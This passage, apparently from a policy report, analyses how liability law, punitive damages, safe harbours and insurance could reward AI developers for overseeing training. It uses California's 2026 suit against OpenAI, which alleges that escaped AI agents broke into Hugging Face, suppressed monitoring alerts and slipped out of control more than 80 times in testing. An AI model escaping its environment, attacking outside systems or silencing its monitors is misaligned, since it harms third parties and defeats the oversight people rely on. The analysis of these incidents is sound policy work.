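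Even that may be optimistic. Weil expects carelessness to be extremely hard to prove, because the victim has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. The victim normally has to show that the step would probably have worked. The oversight in the running example prevents only two accidents in five, so a victim relying on those odds alone would always lose, however careless the developer had been.

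Detailed training logs could solve this problem, because an expert could run the missing monitor on them and see whether it would have flagged the model's behaviour before the accident.

Ramakrishnan also proposes changing the rules of proof. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could use its monitoring records in its defence. This "malfunction doctrine" would hold a larger share of careless developers liable, and probably a larger share of careful ones too. If u rose from 50% to 80% and w from 10% to 20%, L would rise from $22m to $34m.

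He also wants courts to let victims recover for purely economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. The change would matter for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was physically hurt.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts look at the AI system itself when deciding whether a developer was careful. Courts would treat the system's safety architecture as evidence of the standard of care, and map how the developer, the user and any other companies contributed to the harm. A court could examine a safety architecture more easily than a developer's intentions. But the existence of a monitor is evidence that the developer had an oversight process, not that the process worked.

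#### Records can also convict

A log showing that a developer ignored alarms is about the best evidence a victim could have. Suppose a careless developer faces a claim for $50m in damages, and would have a 90% chance of losing if it kept full records but only a 50% chance if it kept poor ones. Its expected damages would be $45m with full records and $25m with poor ones, so keeping poor records would save it an expected $20m.

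Ramakrishnan thinks this is a serious flaw in liability for frontier AI. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do, but the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose it. He does not think courts or legislatures can fix this by changing liability rules, and concludes that government or neutral experts must have the power to check developers' work beforehand.

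American courts can already punish a party for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that does not help if the records never existed. A legislature could make courts presume carelessness when a frontier developer has no proper training logs. Developers would then no longer gain by keeping poor records, though the presumption wouldn't make them look for dangers that nobody has told them to test for.

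### Punitive damages for near misses

Under either negligence or strict liability, a developer cannot pay more in damages than it has. Friedman would make other frontier developers pay the shortfall. Weil would collect it from the responsible developer before the catastrophe, by adding punitive damages to the award after a smaller accident.

In his plan, the smaller accident has to come from the same kind of danger as the catastrophe. The developer pays compensation for the harm it caused, plus an amount for the much larger harm it risked and could never have paid for.

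In the running example, the expected harm that the developer could not pay for is $150m without the oversight. Suppose each training run also has a 10% chance of a smaller incident that does $10m of harm. To make the developer bear the whole $150m, a court would have to award $1.5bn in punitive damages after each such incident.

If the oversight cut both risks by the same proportion, the chance of a smaller incident would fall to 6%, which would save the developer $60m in expected punitive damages. With the $20m it saves on the large accident, L would be $80m, the full benefit to society, so the developer would buy the oversight. The tax on risk produced the same $60m saving, but the developer pays punitive damages only if it has an incident.

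The plan depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of one were only 1%, the right award would be $15bn, which the developer couldn't pay either. The developer has $5bn, so it can pay the right award only if the chance is at least 3%. In a discussion below his summary, Weil concedes that the plan would not work well if the people running AI companies expected few warning shots.

A developer might also find a cheap way to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. A $5m filter that cut small incidents from 10% to 6% would save it the same $60m in punitive damages, even if the filter did not make the $20bn accident less likely. Weil would make the award depend heavily on how far precautions against the small harm would also prevent the large one. This is right in principle, but judges would have to estimate that link, so they would again need to understand training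 methods. Strict liability was supposed to make that unnecessary.

A third problem is that companies have a strong incentive to hide an incident that can cost them $1.5bn, particularly if it happens inside the company and the victim doesn't know who was responsible.

Existing law would not allow such awards. Weil explains that punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and that no court has based them on a risk that never materialised. He expects legislatures to be more willing than judges to change this. The US Constitution may also limit such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 150 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award of more than 500 times the actual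 damages, and the lead opinion considered the harm the defendant's scheme might have done.

### A presumption of care

Other reformers would reduce liability for developers that can show good oversight. SB 813, which California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had state-supervised private bodies certify AI developers. If someone sued a certified developer, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The bill did not pass that year.

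Such a presumption may be worth little. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption matters only if the law requires stronger evidence to overcome it. If it does, and the chance that a court wrongly blames a careful developer falls from 10% to 2%, the developer in the running example saves $2.4m.

A careful developer already has little to fear from a negligence suit, so the presumption becomes more valuable if other reforms make it easier to sue. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, with u at 80%, L was $34m. A presumption that lowered w from 20% to 2% would raise L to $39.4m. The two reforms therefore work well together, although AI companies would presumably prefer the presumption alone.

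### A full safe harbour

A safe harbour removes liability altogether for developers that meet stated conditions. In the running example, a developer without the oversight expects to pay 1% × $5bn = $50m in damages. If the oversight qualified it for the safe harbour, it would pay nothing, so L would be $50m, just enough to cover the cost of the oversight.

The $30m subsidy has the same effect on the developer, but somebody else pays for it.

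| | Liability, no oversight | Oversight with a full shield | Oversight with a $30m subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected cost | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Expected harm | $200m | $120m | $120m |
| Expected compensation to victims | $50m | Nothing | $30m |
| Harm left uncompensated | $150m | $120m | $90m |
| Cost to taxpayers | Nothing | Nothing | $30m |
| Damages if the accident happens | $5bn | Nothing | $5bn |

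The shield works like a $30m subsidy paid for by the victims. On average, people outside the company are still better off than with no oversight because fewer of them get hurt, but those who do get hurt receive no compensation.

The shield also removes any reason for a developer to do more oversight than it requires. Suppose another $2m of oversight would reduce the chance of an accident from 0.6% to 0.5%, and society would gain $20m as a result. A strictly liable developer would buy the extra oversight, because it would save $5m in damages. A fully shielded developer would not buy it, since it would save nothing.

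A partial shield avoids both problems but may not persuade the developer. If a certified developer still had to pay half the damages, L would be $35m, so the developer would also need a $15m subsidy.

#### Replies from supporters

Supporters reply that the certifier can raise the standard over time, and that a developer that fails to keep up loses its protection. This helps when the shield is worth much more than the oversight costs, but in the running example the shield is worth only $50m. If the certifier added the $2m measure to its requirements, certification would cost $52m, so the developer would give up both certification and the shield.

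The safe harbour is a strong incentive only where it takes strong legal claims away from victims. Its proponents also argue that victims lose little, because they would rarely win a negligence case against an AI company anyway. If so, the shield is worth little to the company too. If victims would win only half their cases against careless developers, for example, the shield saves the developer $25m, which no longer covers the $50m cost of oversight.

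Their better argument is about predictability. Juries in different states could reach different conclusions about the same training run, years after it ended, and a developer has to pay its lawyers even when it wins. A company that dislikes uncertainty might value a clear rule at well over the $50m in the example. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers this kind of certainty if they accept certification by private bodies that the government authorises. The protection would cover only liability for customers' misuse of a model, so developers would still be liable for an accident during training. The plan would therefore harm victims less than a full shield would, but it wouldn't help in the running example.

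Safe harbours exist in other fields. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised standard. In 1986, Congress restricted lawsuits against manufacturers of childhood vaccines but set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured people. A similar fund could replace the lost $30m of expected compensation in the AI example. All frontier developers would have to pay into it, because charging only certified ones would cancel the advantage of being certified.

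### The law in late 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law caps penalties at $1m, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that relied more on liability.

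The $1m limit on penalties for breaking SB 53 is 2% of the cost of the oversight in the running example. It doesn't cap damages, which victims can still sue for under ordinary law. Developers can also owe a penalty for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks. This gives written promises some legal force, but also gives developers a reason to write vague ones.

Schwarcz and Wolff support an emphasis on reporting. They doubt that stricter liability would make most AI systems safer, mainly because they expect insurers to take over the risk without knowing how to reduce it. They hope mandatory reports will show which safeguards work. The reports could also help victims prove their cases, so a reporting requirement may strengthen liability indirectly.

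Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people were partly to blame. For example, a developer whose model broke out of a test environment could argue that nobody could have expected the escape, but not that the model acted autonomously.

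The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, the EU's main plan for AI negligence claims, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, gives developers some reason to document oversight. It covers software, including AI, and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A developer with missing training records could find it hard to overcome that presumption.

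But the directive covers harm to individuals from products on the market. It would not cover Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and the models that attacked it were unreleased. American product liability has a similar gap, and Ramakrishnan lists the internal use of models among that law's limits.

The US federal government has considered overriding state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft federal legislation that would replace many of them. An executive order cannot override a state's liability rules, but Congress could. If Congress removed liability without requiring oversight in return, L in the running example would fall from $20m to zero and the gap would grow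 from $30m to $50m.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the filing describes an attack by about 700 AI agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

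The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* largely concerns oversight during training. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which matters because California still allows a defence based on foreseeability.

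OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

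If other labs have the same problem, this could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. That argument would be a weak defence to negligence, since American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. But Bonta has not accused OpenAI of negligence. He relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the public shares.

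This choice makes the suit an imperfect test of whether poor oversight creates liability for damages. A ruling for California could establish that inadequate monitoring during training is unlawful, but it would not settle how much a victim could collect. The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, along with restitution, profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

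The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Reaching $50m would take 10,000 violations, which is possible if the court counts misleading statements to customers separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for many thousands of violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh.

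#### What a ruling would reward

The effect on oversight depends on which argument succeeds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring that it did not provide. If he wins only on that point, a developer could comply either by monitoring properly or by promising less, which would save it $50m. If the court rules that unsafe training is itself a public nuisance, a developer would have to monitor properly or stop the dangerous training.

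Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, makes a similar argument in a private lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in September over the same break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group calls it an unfair business practice for OpenAI to leave others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. It is also asking for an injunction, which would impose a mandate rather than a price. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the injunction will lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

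Florida is testing negligence and strict liability more directly in its suit for damages against OpenAI and Sam Altman, described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the suit concerns ChatGPT, a released product, so it may have little bearing on models that are never released. When California filed its own suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, Boone counted at least eight states with such suits.

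California's case also partly supports Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. But Bonta also faults OpenAI for withholding information. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. If the court treats the missing disclosures as worse than the published ones, developers will have a reason to keep reporting what their monitors find.

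## How an insurer could price oversight

A developer that expects lawsuits can pay an insurer to bear some of the cost. The reward for oversight then has to be a lower premium (P in the inequality), so insurance can strengthen, weaken or preserve the incentive, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

### What goes into a premium

premium = expected payout + expenses + charge for uncertainty

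The expected payout is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. Expenses include staff, brokers' commissions and inspections. The charge for uncertainty pays for the capital the insurer keeps in reserve in case a claim is large or its estimate of the risk is wrong.

If the developer in the running example wants $1bn of cover, the expected payout without the extra oversight is 1% of that, or $10m. With hypothetical expenses of $4m and an uncertainty charge of $6m, the premium is $20m. The oversight reduces the expected payout to $6m, so the premium should fall to $16m if the expenses and uncertainty charge stay the same.

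These figures would be normal for an established kind of business insurance. Trout reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, and here the share is 50% without the oversight. The premium is 2% of the cover. Insurance that covers technology companies when their products fail customers typically costs 0.3% to 3% of the cover, and cyber insurance 0.05% to 0.5%.

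Catastrophic AI risk would cost much more to insure. After talking to insurers, Trout expected them to charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered, for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to sell much more than $500m. At 8%, a $500m policy would cost $40m, eight times the expected payout of $5m in the running example.

When uncertainty makes up so much of the price, evidence about the oversight can save the developer more than the reduction in risk does. The oversight lowers the expected payout on that policy by $2m. But if an independent evaluator's report on the oversight persuaded the insurer to cut its rate from 8% to 5%, the developer would save $15m.

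### The running example with insurance

Without insurance, the oversight saves the developer $20m in expected damages. Suppose the developer buys $1bn of cover at a flat premium, which is the same with or without the oversight. The insurer would then pay $1bn of the potential $5bn loss, leaving the developer to pay $4bn, so the oversight would save the developer only $16m. This weaker motive to take care is called moral hazard.

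A risk-rated premium, which is based on the developer's own expected losses, would fall by $4m and bring the total saving back to $20m. Buying more risk-rated cover, up to $5bn, would shift more of the saving from damages to premiums without changing the total.

| Insurance | Saved in damages | Saved in premiums | Total gain from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | Nothing | $20m |
| $1bn, flat premium | $16m | Nothing | $16m |
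| $1bn, risk-rated | $16m | $4m | $20m |
| $5bn, flat premium | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5bn, risk-rated | Nothing | $20m | $20m |
| $20bn, compulsory and risk-rated | Nothing | $80m | $80m |

(The table leaves out expenses and assumes that the uncertainty charge does not change.)

The gain rises above $20m only when the policy covers harm that the developer could not have paid for. With $20bn of cover, oversight cuts the expected payout from $200m to $120m, and the developer gets the full $80m benefit to society. That is more than the $50m cost of oversight, so the developer buys the oversight. But it would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it would pay at least $200m to avoid an expected loss of $50m.

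Compulsory cover at a flat premium would be worse than no insurance, because the developer would save nothing by being careful. The premium would have to reflect at least 62.5% of the reduction in risk to make the oversight worth buying.

The table assumes that victims collect $5bn in total under the smaller policies. If they could collect $1bn from the $1bn policy on top of the developer's own $5bn, the developer would still lose everything in an accident. The oversight would then save the developer $20m with a flat premium and $24m with a risk-rated one. But such a policy protects only the victims, so the developer would have little reason to buy it.

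### What else an insurer can do

To offer a discount for oversight, an insurer must estimate how much the oversight reduces risk. Discounts can work well when the insurer can monitor the customer's behavior. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, although they were already safer than average.

A deductible, the first part of a loss that the customer has to pay, needs no such estimate. With $5bn of flat-rate cover, a $1bn deductible leaves the developer with $1bn at stake, so it gains $4m from the oversight instead of nothing. Some legal scholars see a deductible as just a way of buying less insurance. Trout thinks even a small deductible can have an effect on behaviour that is large for its size, but a $4m gain would not persuade a developer to spend $50m on oversight.

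An insurer can also make the oversight a condition of cover. It could, for example, require the developer to monitor 95% of its training episodes, and refuse to pay a claim if the developer had switched the monitors off. The insurer would need to know whether the developer met the condition, but wouldn't need to know what the oversight was worth. The policy would have to be worth $30m more to the developer than it cost. That is possible if customers insist on the developer having the policy, and Trout says business customers practically require some kinds of liability and cyber insurance.

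Conditions and discounts both depend on inspection. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and uses the results to set premiums. An AI insurer could do the same for training runs, but only if the policy is large enough to justify the expense. At the earlier hypothetical rate of $1m per person-year, an inspection like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would cost about $0.5m. The oversight saves the insurer 0.4% of the cover, so the inspection pays for itself only on policies above $125m. Similarly, people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100m get disproportionate attention.

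An insurer that cannot judge a risk can also refuse the customer or exclude that risk from the policy. An exclusion leaves the developer's own $5bn at stake, so its gain from the oversight is $20m. In this example, a developer with no cover has a stronger incentive to pay for oversight than one with cheap cover from an insurer that doesn't check what oversight it has.

### When insurers reduce harm

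In Trout's framework, insurance creates moral hazard, but an insurer can also make customers more careful by inspecting, setting conditions and adjusting its prices. He calls the result a "net regulatory effect" if customers end up more careful than they would have been without insurance.

An insurer can make companies more careful only if something was already making them careless. If courts worked perfectly and every company judged its risks correctly and could pay for them, an insurer would have nothing to improve. Trout therefore starts by looking for distortions, and finds several at frontier developers besides their limited ability to pay, including the race for market share, too little safety research, and the damage that one company's accident would do to the whole industry's reputation. Managers may also neglect a rare accident because they expect to have left before it happens,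 but the company has to pay a premium now.

Insurance could also correct the distortion caused by overconfidence, even for harm that the developer can afford. The earlier developer that estimated every risk at a quarter of its true size expected to save only $5m in damages. With $5bn of risk-rated cover, it would save $20m in premiums, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate. But that developer would refuse to pay a $50m premium for cover it thinks is worth $12.5m. Trout likewise expects overconfident companies to buy too little insurance, which is one of his reasons for making it compulsory.

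He then asks whether the insurer is likely to do enough to overcome moral hazard. The conditions that help are:

- The customers are large companies that can supply good information about their risks.
- The possible losses are so large that the insurer has to study their causes in advance and cannot wait for claims data.
- The insurer specialises in the industry, or its own customers own it.
- It has few competitors. Otherwise, rivals can undercut it after it has paid to make a customer safer.
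- The law is stable, and liability is clear and preferably strict.

The last condition matters because an insurer wants to reduce its payouts, and it can do that without reducing harm. For example, the insurer might help a developer keep damaging evidence out of court. Strict liability leaves less room for such tactics because the claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance in which cover for small, frequent leaks sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for catastrophic pollution appeared to make them more careful. Insurers have also done badly with dangers that nobody had thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

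Frontier developers are few, large and well informed, which suits an insurer. But AI law is unsettled, claims data hardly exist, and the technology changes quickly. Trout accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's argument that insurers will struggle to tell one developer's risk from another's, but replies that insurers could at least base premiums on easily checked facts, such as the size of a company's operations. This might discourage a developer from training too many risky models, but it would not reward oversight, because a premium based on the size of the training run would be the same whether or not the developer spent the $50m.

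Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so has a stake in his conclusions, although he says he completed the research before he joined and without the company's money. He is critical of the existing market and thinks insurers will do little about catastrophic AI risk unless governments intervene.

### The market in 2026

Since 1 January, American insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, published by the insurance data company Verisk, to their general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to outsiders. Some insurers have written their own exclusions. One from W. R. Berkley excludes the development of AI as well as its use, so it could plausibly apply to an accident during training.

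Many older policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because nobody knows whether the policy would pay until someone makes a claim. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that most of the insurance industry's exposure to AI agents is silent and that insurers are not charging for it. A developer with silent cover, like one with a flat premium, would not pay less for insurance if it added oversight.

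Specialist insurers offer explicit AI cover, usually for a particular kind of failure. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, describe products including these:

| Provider | Main risk | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Sold since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors, including false statements | Up to $25m since January 2026 |
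| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50m, linked to an audit called AIUC-1 |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to deepfakes | Announced in December 2025 |
| Apollo ibott | Harm from autonomous systems | Autonomous vehicle programme for Uber, with the broker Marsh |

The largest limit in the table, AIUC's $50m, is only 1% of the $5bn that the developer in the running example could pay on its own. If AIUC's policy covered the accident and its premium fully reflected the risk, the oversight would lower that premium by $200,000, which is less than half the cost of the inspection.

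#### Mapping 55 threats

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination using public documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

They found no public position on 969 combinations, about two-thirds of the total. Of the other 461, insurers claimed to cover 53%, were silent on 28% and excluded 20%. Insurers claimed to cover copyright and other intellectual property claims in nine products, and a model's false statements in eight.

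The 53% probably overstates what insurers would pay for. The contracts are mostly private, so Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and they describe their count as an upper bound. They may also have undercounted exclusions, because they treated only three threats as excluded by Verisk's wording, and a literal reading could exclude many more.

The study singles out the failure of a model used by thousands of businesses as a new kind of problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10m loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100m a year and will rarely pay more than $200m. If all the losses come from one shared model, it has a 1% chance each year of paying $10bn and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital,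 so it has to add much more to its premiums for uncertainty. No product in the study covers this risk across many customers at once.

### Does any insurer reward supervised training?

The public evidence does not settle this. Leung and colleagues recorded which threats insurers cover, not how they calculate premiums, and an insurer could give a discount in a private contract without outsiders knowing. But the products in the study are mainly for AI systems in use, and the threats come largely from lists of security problems in deployed systems, such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. Eight products do claim to cover one threat to training, data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.

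Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, already ask for some evidence that customers manage their risks. Those covering employment claims, for example, want documented controls against bias. AIUC's audit goes further, but a $50m policy gives the insurer little reason to pay someone to examine a frontier training run closely.

Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask about a system's safeguards and how the customer manages AI, and require performance tests and red teaming. They want insurers to use the test scores in setting premiums, because the technology changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide. Trout's co-authors include people from the insurer QBE, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the idea has some support in the insurance and AI industries, but these are proposals for what insurers should do.

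An insurer that wanted to reward oversight would need evidence from the training run itself, such as the share of planted faults that the overseers caught. It could learn little about how the developer supervised training from a finished model's scores, just as the government learns little about this from testing the models it buys. Those scores would also come too late for an accident before release, such as the Hugging Face breach.

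Developers could also benefit through their customers' insurance. If 10,000 businesses each saved $3,000 on insurance because they used a well-supervised model, the savings would total $30m, and the developer could charge more for the model. But Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside company's model, because they consider that risk uninsurable for now. An insurer that follows this advice has much less reason to care how the developer trained the model.

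### Do frontier developers buy insurance?

AI developers buy some insurance, but far less than they might need. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even if the full $300m covered the accident in the running example and the premium fully reflected the risk, the oversight would reduce OpenAI's premium by only $1.2m.

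Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle claims that their insurers would not fully cover. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5bn copyright settlement, according to the company's October 2026 IPO filing, as reported in Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic also warns in the filing that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI accident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

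OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives if the law allows it. A captive can set money aside for a bad year, but its premiums only move money within the group. If OpenAI's captive charged it $4m less for good oversight, the captive would have $4m less and the group would bear the same losses. The group's incentive to pay for oversight would therefore be the same as with no insurance. A captive is also unlikely to overrule its parent about how dangerous a training run is.

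Anthropic can now pay for very large losses itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it has $131bn on hand, so Trout's 2025 doubts about whether it could pay $20bn are out of date. Not all of that money is spare, because Anthropic has also committed roughly $800bn to computing. But if it could pay for all the damage in the running example and expected a court to make it pay, it would buy the oversight without any insurance. A flat-rate policy would only weaken that incentive. For a developer this rich, the best argument for insurance is that an outside insurer might take the risk more seriously than the developer does.

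## What cyber insurance shows about pricing security

An insurer can reward oversight through its prices only if it can tell careful developers from careless ones. Insurers have had a similar problem since the 1990s with cyber insurance, which covers companies for data breaches and attacks on their computers. Security is hard to judge from outside, and when it fails, much of the harm falls on others, such as customers whose data the company has lost.

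### Early hopes

In 1997, getAbstract reports, AIG began selling one of the earliest cyber policies for as little as $2,500 a year, with 25% off for companies that held a security certificate. Insurers had hardly any claims data at the time, so the discount was largely a guess.

The cyber insurance market grew after 2002, when California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Victims who learned of a breach could sue, and companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the hopes that followed. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market. The department expected insurers to improve computer security much as they had improved fire safety, by charging less to customers who installed sprinklers. It thought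 insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for them, and update their terms every year, faster than any regulator could.

Most cyber insurers sent applicants a long questionnaire and then based the price on revenue and industry. The answers could be true and still misleading. For example, a company could say it used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

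### Prices since the ransomware surge

Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware attacks that began in 2019. In these attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also began to turn away companies that lacked certain precautions, including multi-factor authentication.

The table shows what happened to US insurers. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that they paid out in claims.

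| Year | Premiums | Policies | Average premium per policy | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75bn | 4.02m | $685 | Above 50% |
| 2021 | $4.83bn | 3.75m | $1,288 | Above 50% |
| 2022 | $7.26bn | 3.91m | $1,856 | 40–50% |
| 2023 | $7.25bn | 4.37m | $1,659 | 40–50% |
| 2024 | $7.08bn | 4.37m | $1,621 | 48.7% |

The premiums and policy numbers come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), which the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, compiles from insurers' annual filings. The loss ratios come from the American Academy of Actuaries and the rating agency AM Best. The averages are only a rough guide to price, because more than half of the policies are small additions to other business insurance.

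In 2021, premiums rose by 75% while the number of policies fell by 7%, so insurers were charging more per policy. Prices later fell as insurers competed for business. NAIC cites an estimate by the broker Howden that worldwide prices had dropped 22% from their peak in mid-2022. US prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in early 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Premiums for clients of Lockton, another broker, fell by 11% in 2025, according to *Cyber insurance premiums dropped unexpectedly in 2025*.

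Claims worsened at the same time, and the loss ratio rose to 53.0% in 2025, the first time it had passed 50% since the ransomware surge (Mixides (2026), in *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*). Insurers raised prices at once when losses rose in 2020 and 2021, but this time they were still cutting them.

#### What a loss ratio cannot show

An insurer can have a healthy loss ratio without knowing which customers are safe, because it only needs to charge enough in total. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers that each face a possible loss of $1m. Half are careful and have a 1% chance of the loss each year, and half are careless and have a 3% chance. The insurer expects to pay out $20m a year. If it charges everyone $40,000 a year, it collects $40m and has a healthy loss ratio of 50%.

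But a careless customer that spent $15,000 to become careful would save nothing on its premium. If the insurer charged in proportion to risk, careful customers would pay $20,000 and careless ones $60,000, so the same spending would cut the customer's premium by $40,000. The insurer's loss ratio would still be 50%.

Individual insurers' results are also inconclusive. Among the 20 largest groups in 2024, loss ratios ranged from 9% to 96%. Some insurers may have chosen customers better, but luck could produce a wide range in a single year.

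### How much security affected the price

Many US insurers have to show state regulators how they calculate premiums. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) studied these filings and the accompanying questionnaires in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*. The questionnaires had gaps, particularly about the security of a customer's suppliers, through whom attackers often get in. Schneier, in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes their finding that the pricing formulas varied surprisingly in sophistication. Many used a simple flat rate based on expected losses.

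*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) indicates how small the rewards for security were. The study collected all the cyber filings in California and dropped the policies whose price did not depend on revenue, industry or security, which left 26 pricing formulas. An information company with $40m of revenue would pay $3,630 a year. The largest discount was 25%, or about $900, which would not lead a company of that size to hire a security engineer.

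The filings leave out much of the market because surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual or difficult risks, generally do not have to file their prices. These insurers now collect almost two-thirds of US cyber premiums. An underwriter can also reward security by accepting a customer that others have refused, which would not show up in a price formula.

### Matching answers to claims

If underwriters are to price security, they need to know which precautions go with fewer claims. The broker Marsh McLennan tried to find out in 2023. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, analysts matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted incidents that a company had reported to its insurer but that led to no insured loss. For each precaution, they calculated

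signal strength = chance of an incident without the precaution ÷ chance with it

A figure above 1 means that companies with the precaution had fewer incidents.

| Precaution | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on the company's systems | 5.58 |
| Limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on individual devices | 2.23 |
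| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 |
| MFA for remote access | 1.25 |
| MFA for administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| MFA for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| MFA in all three places | 1.44 |

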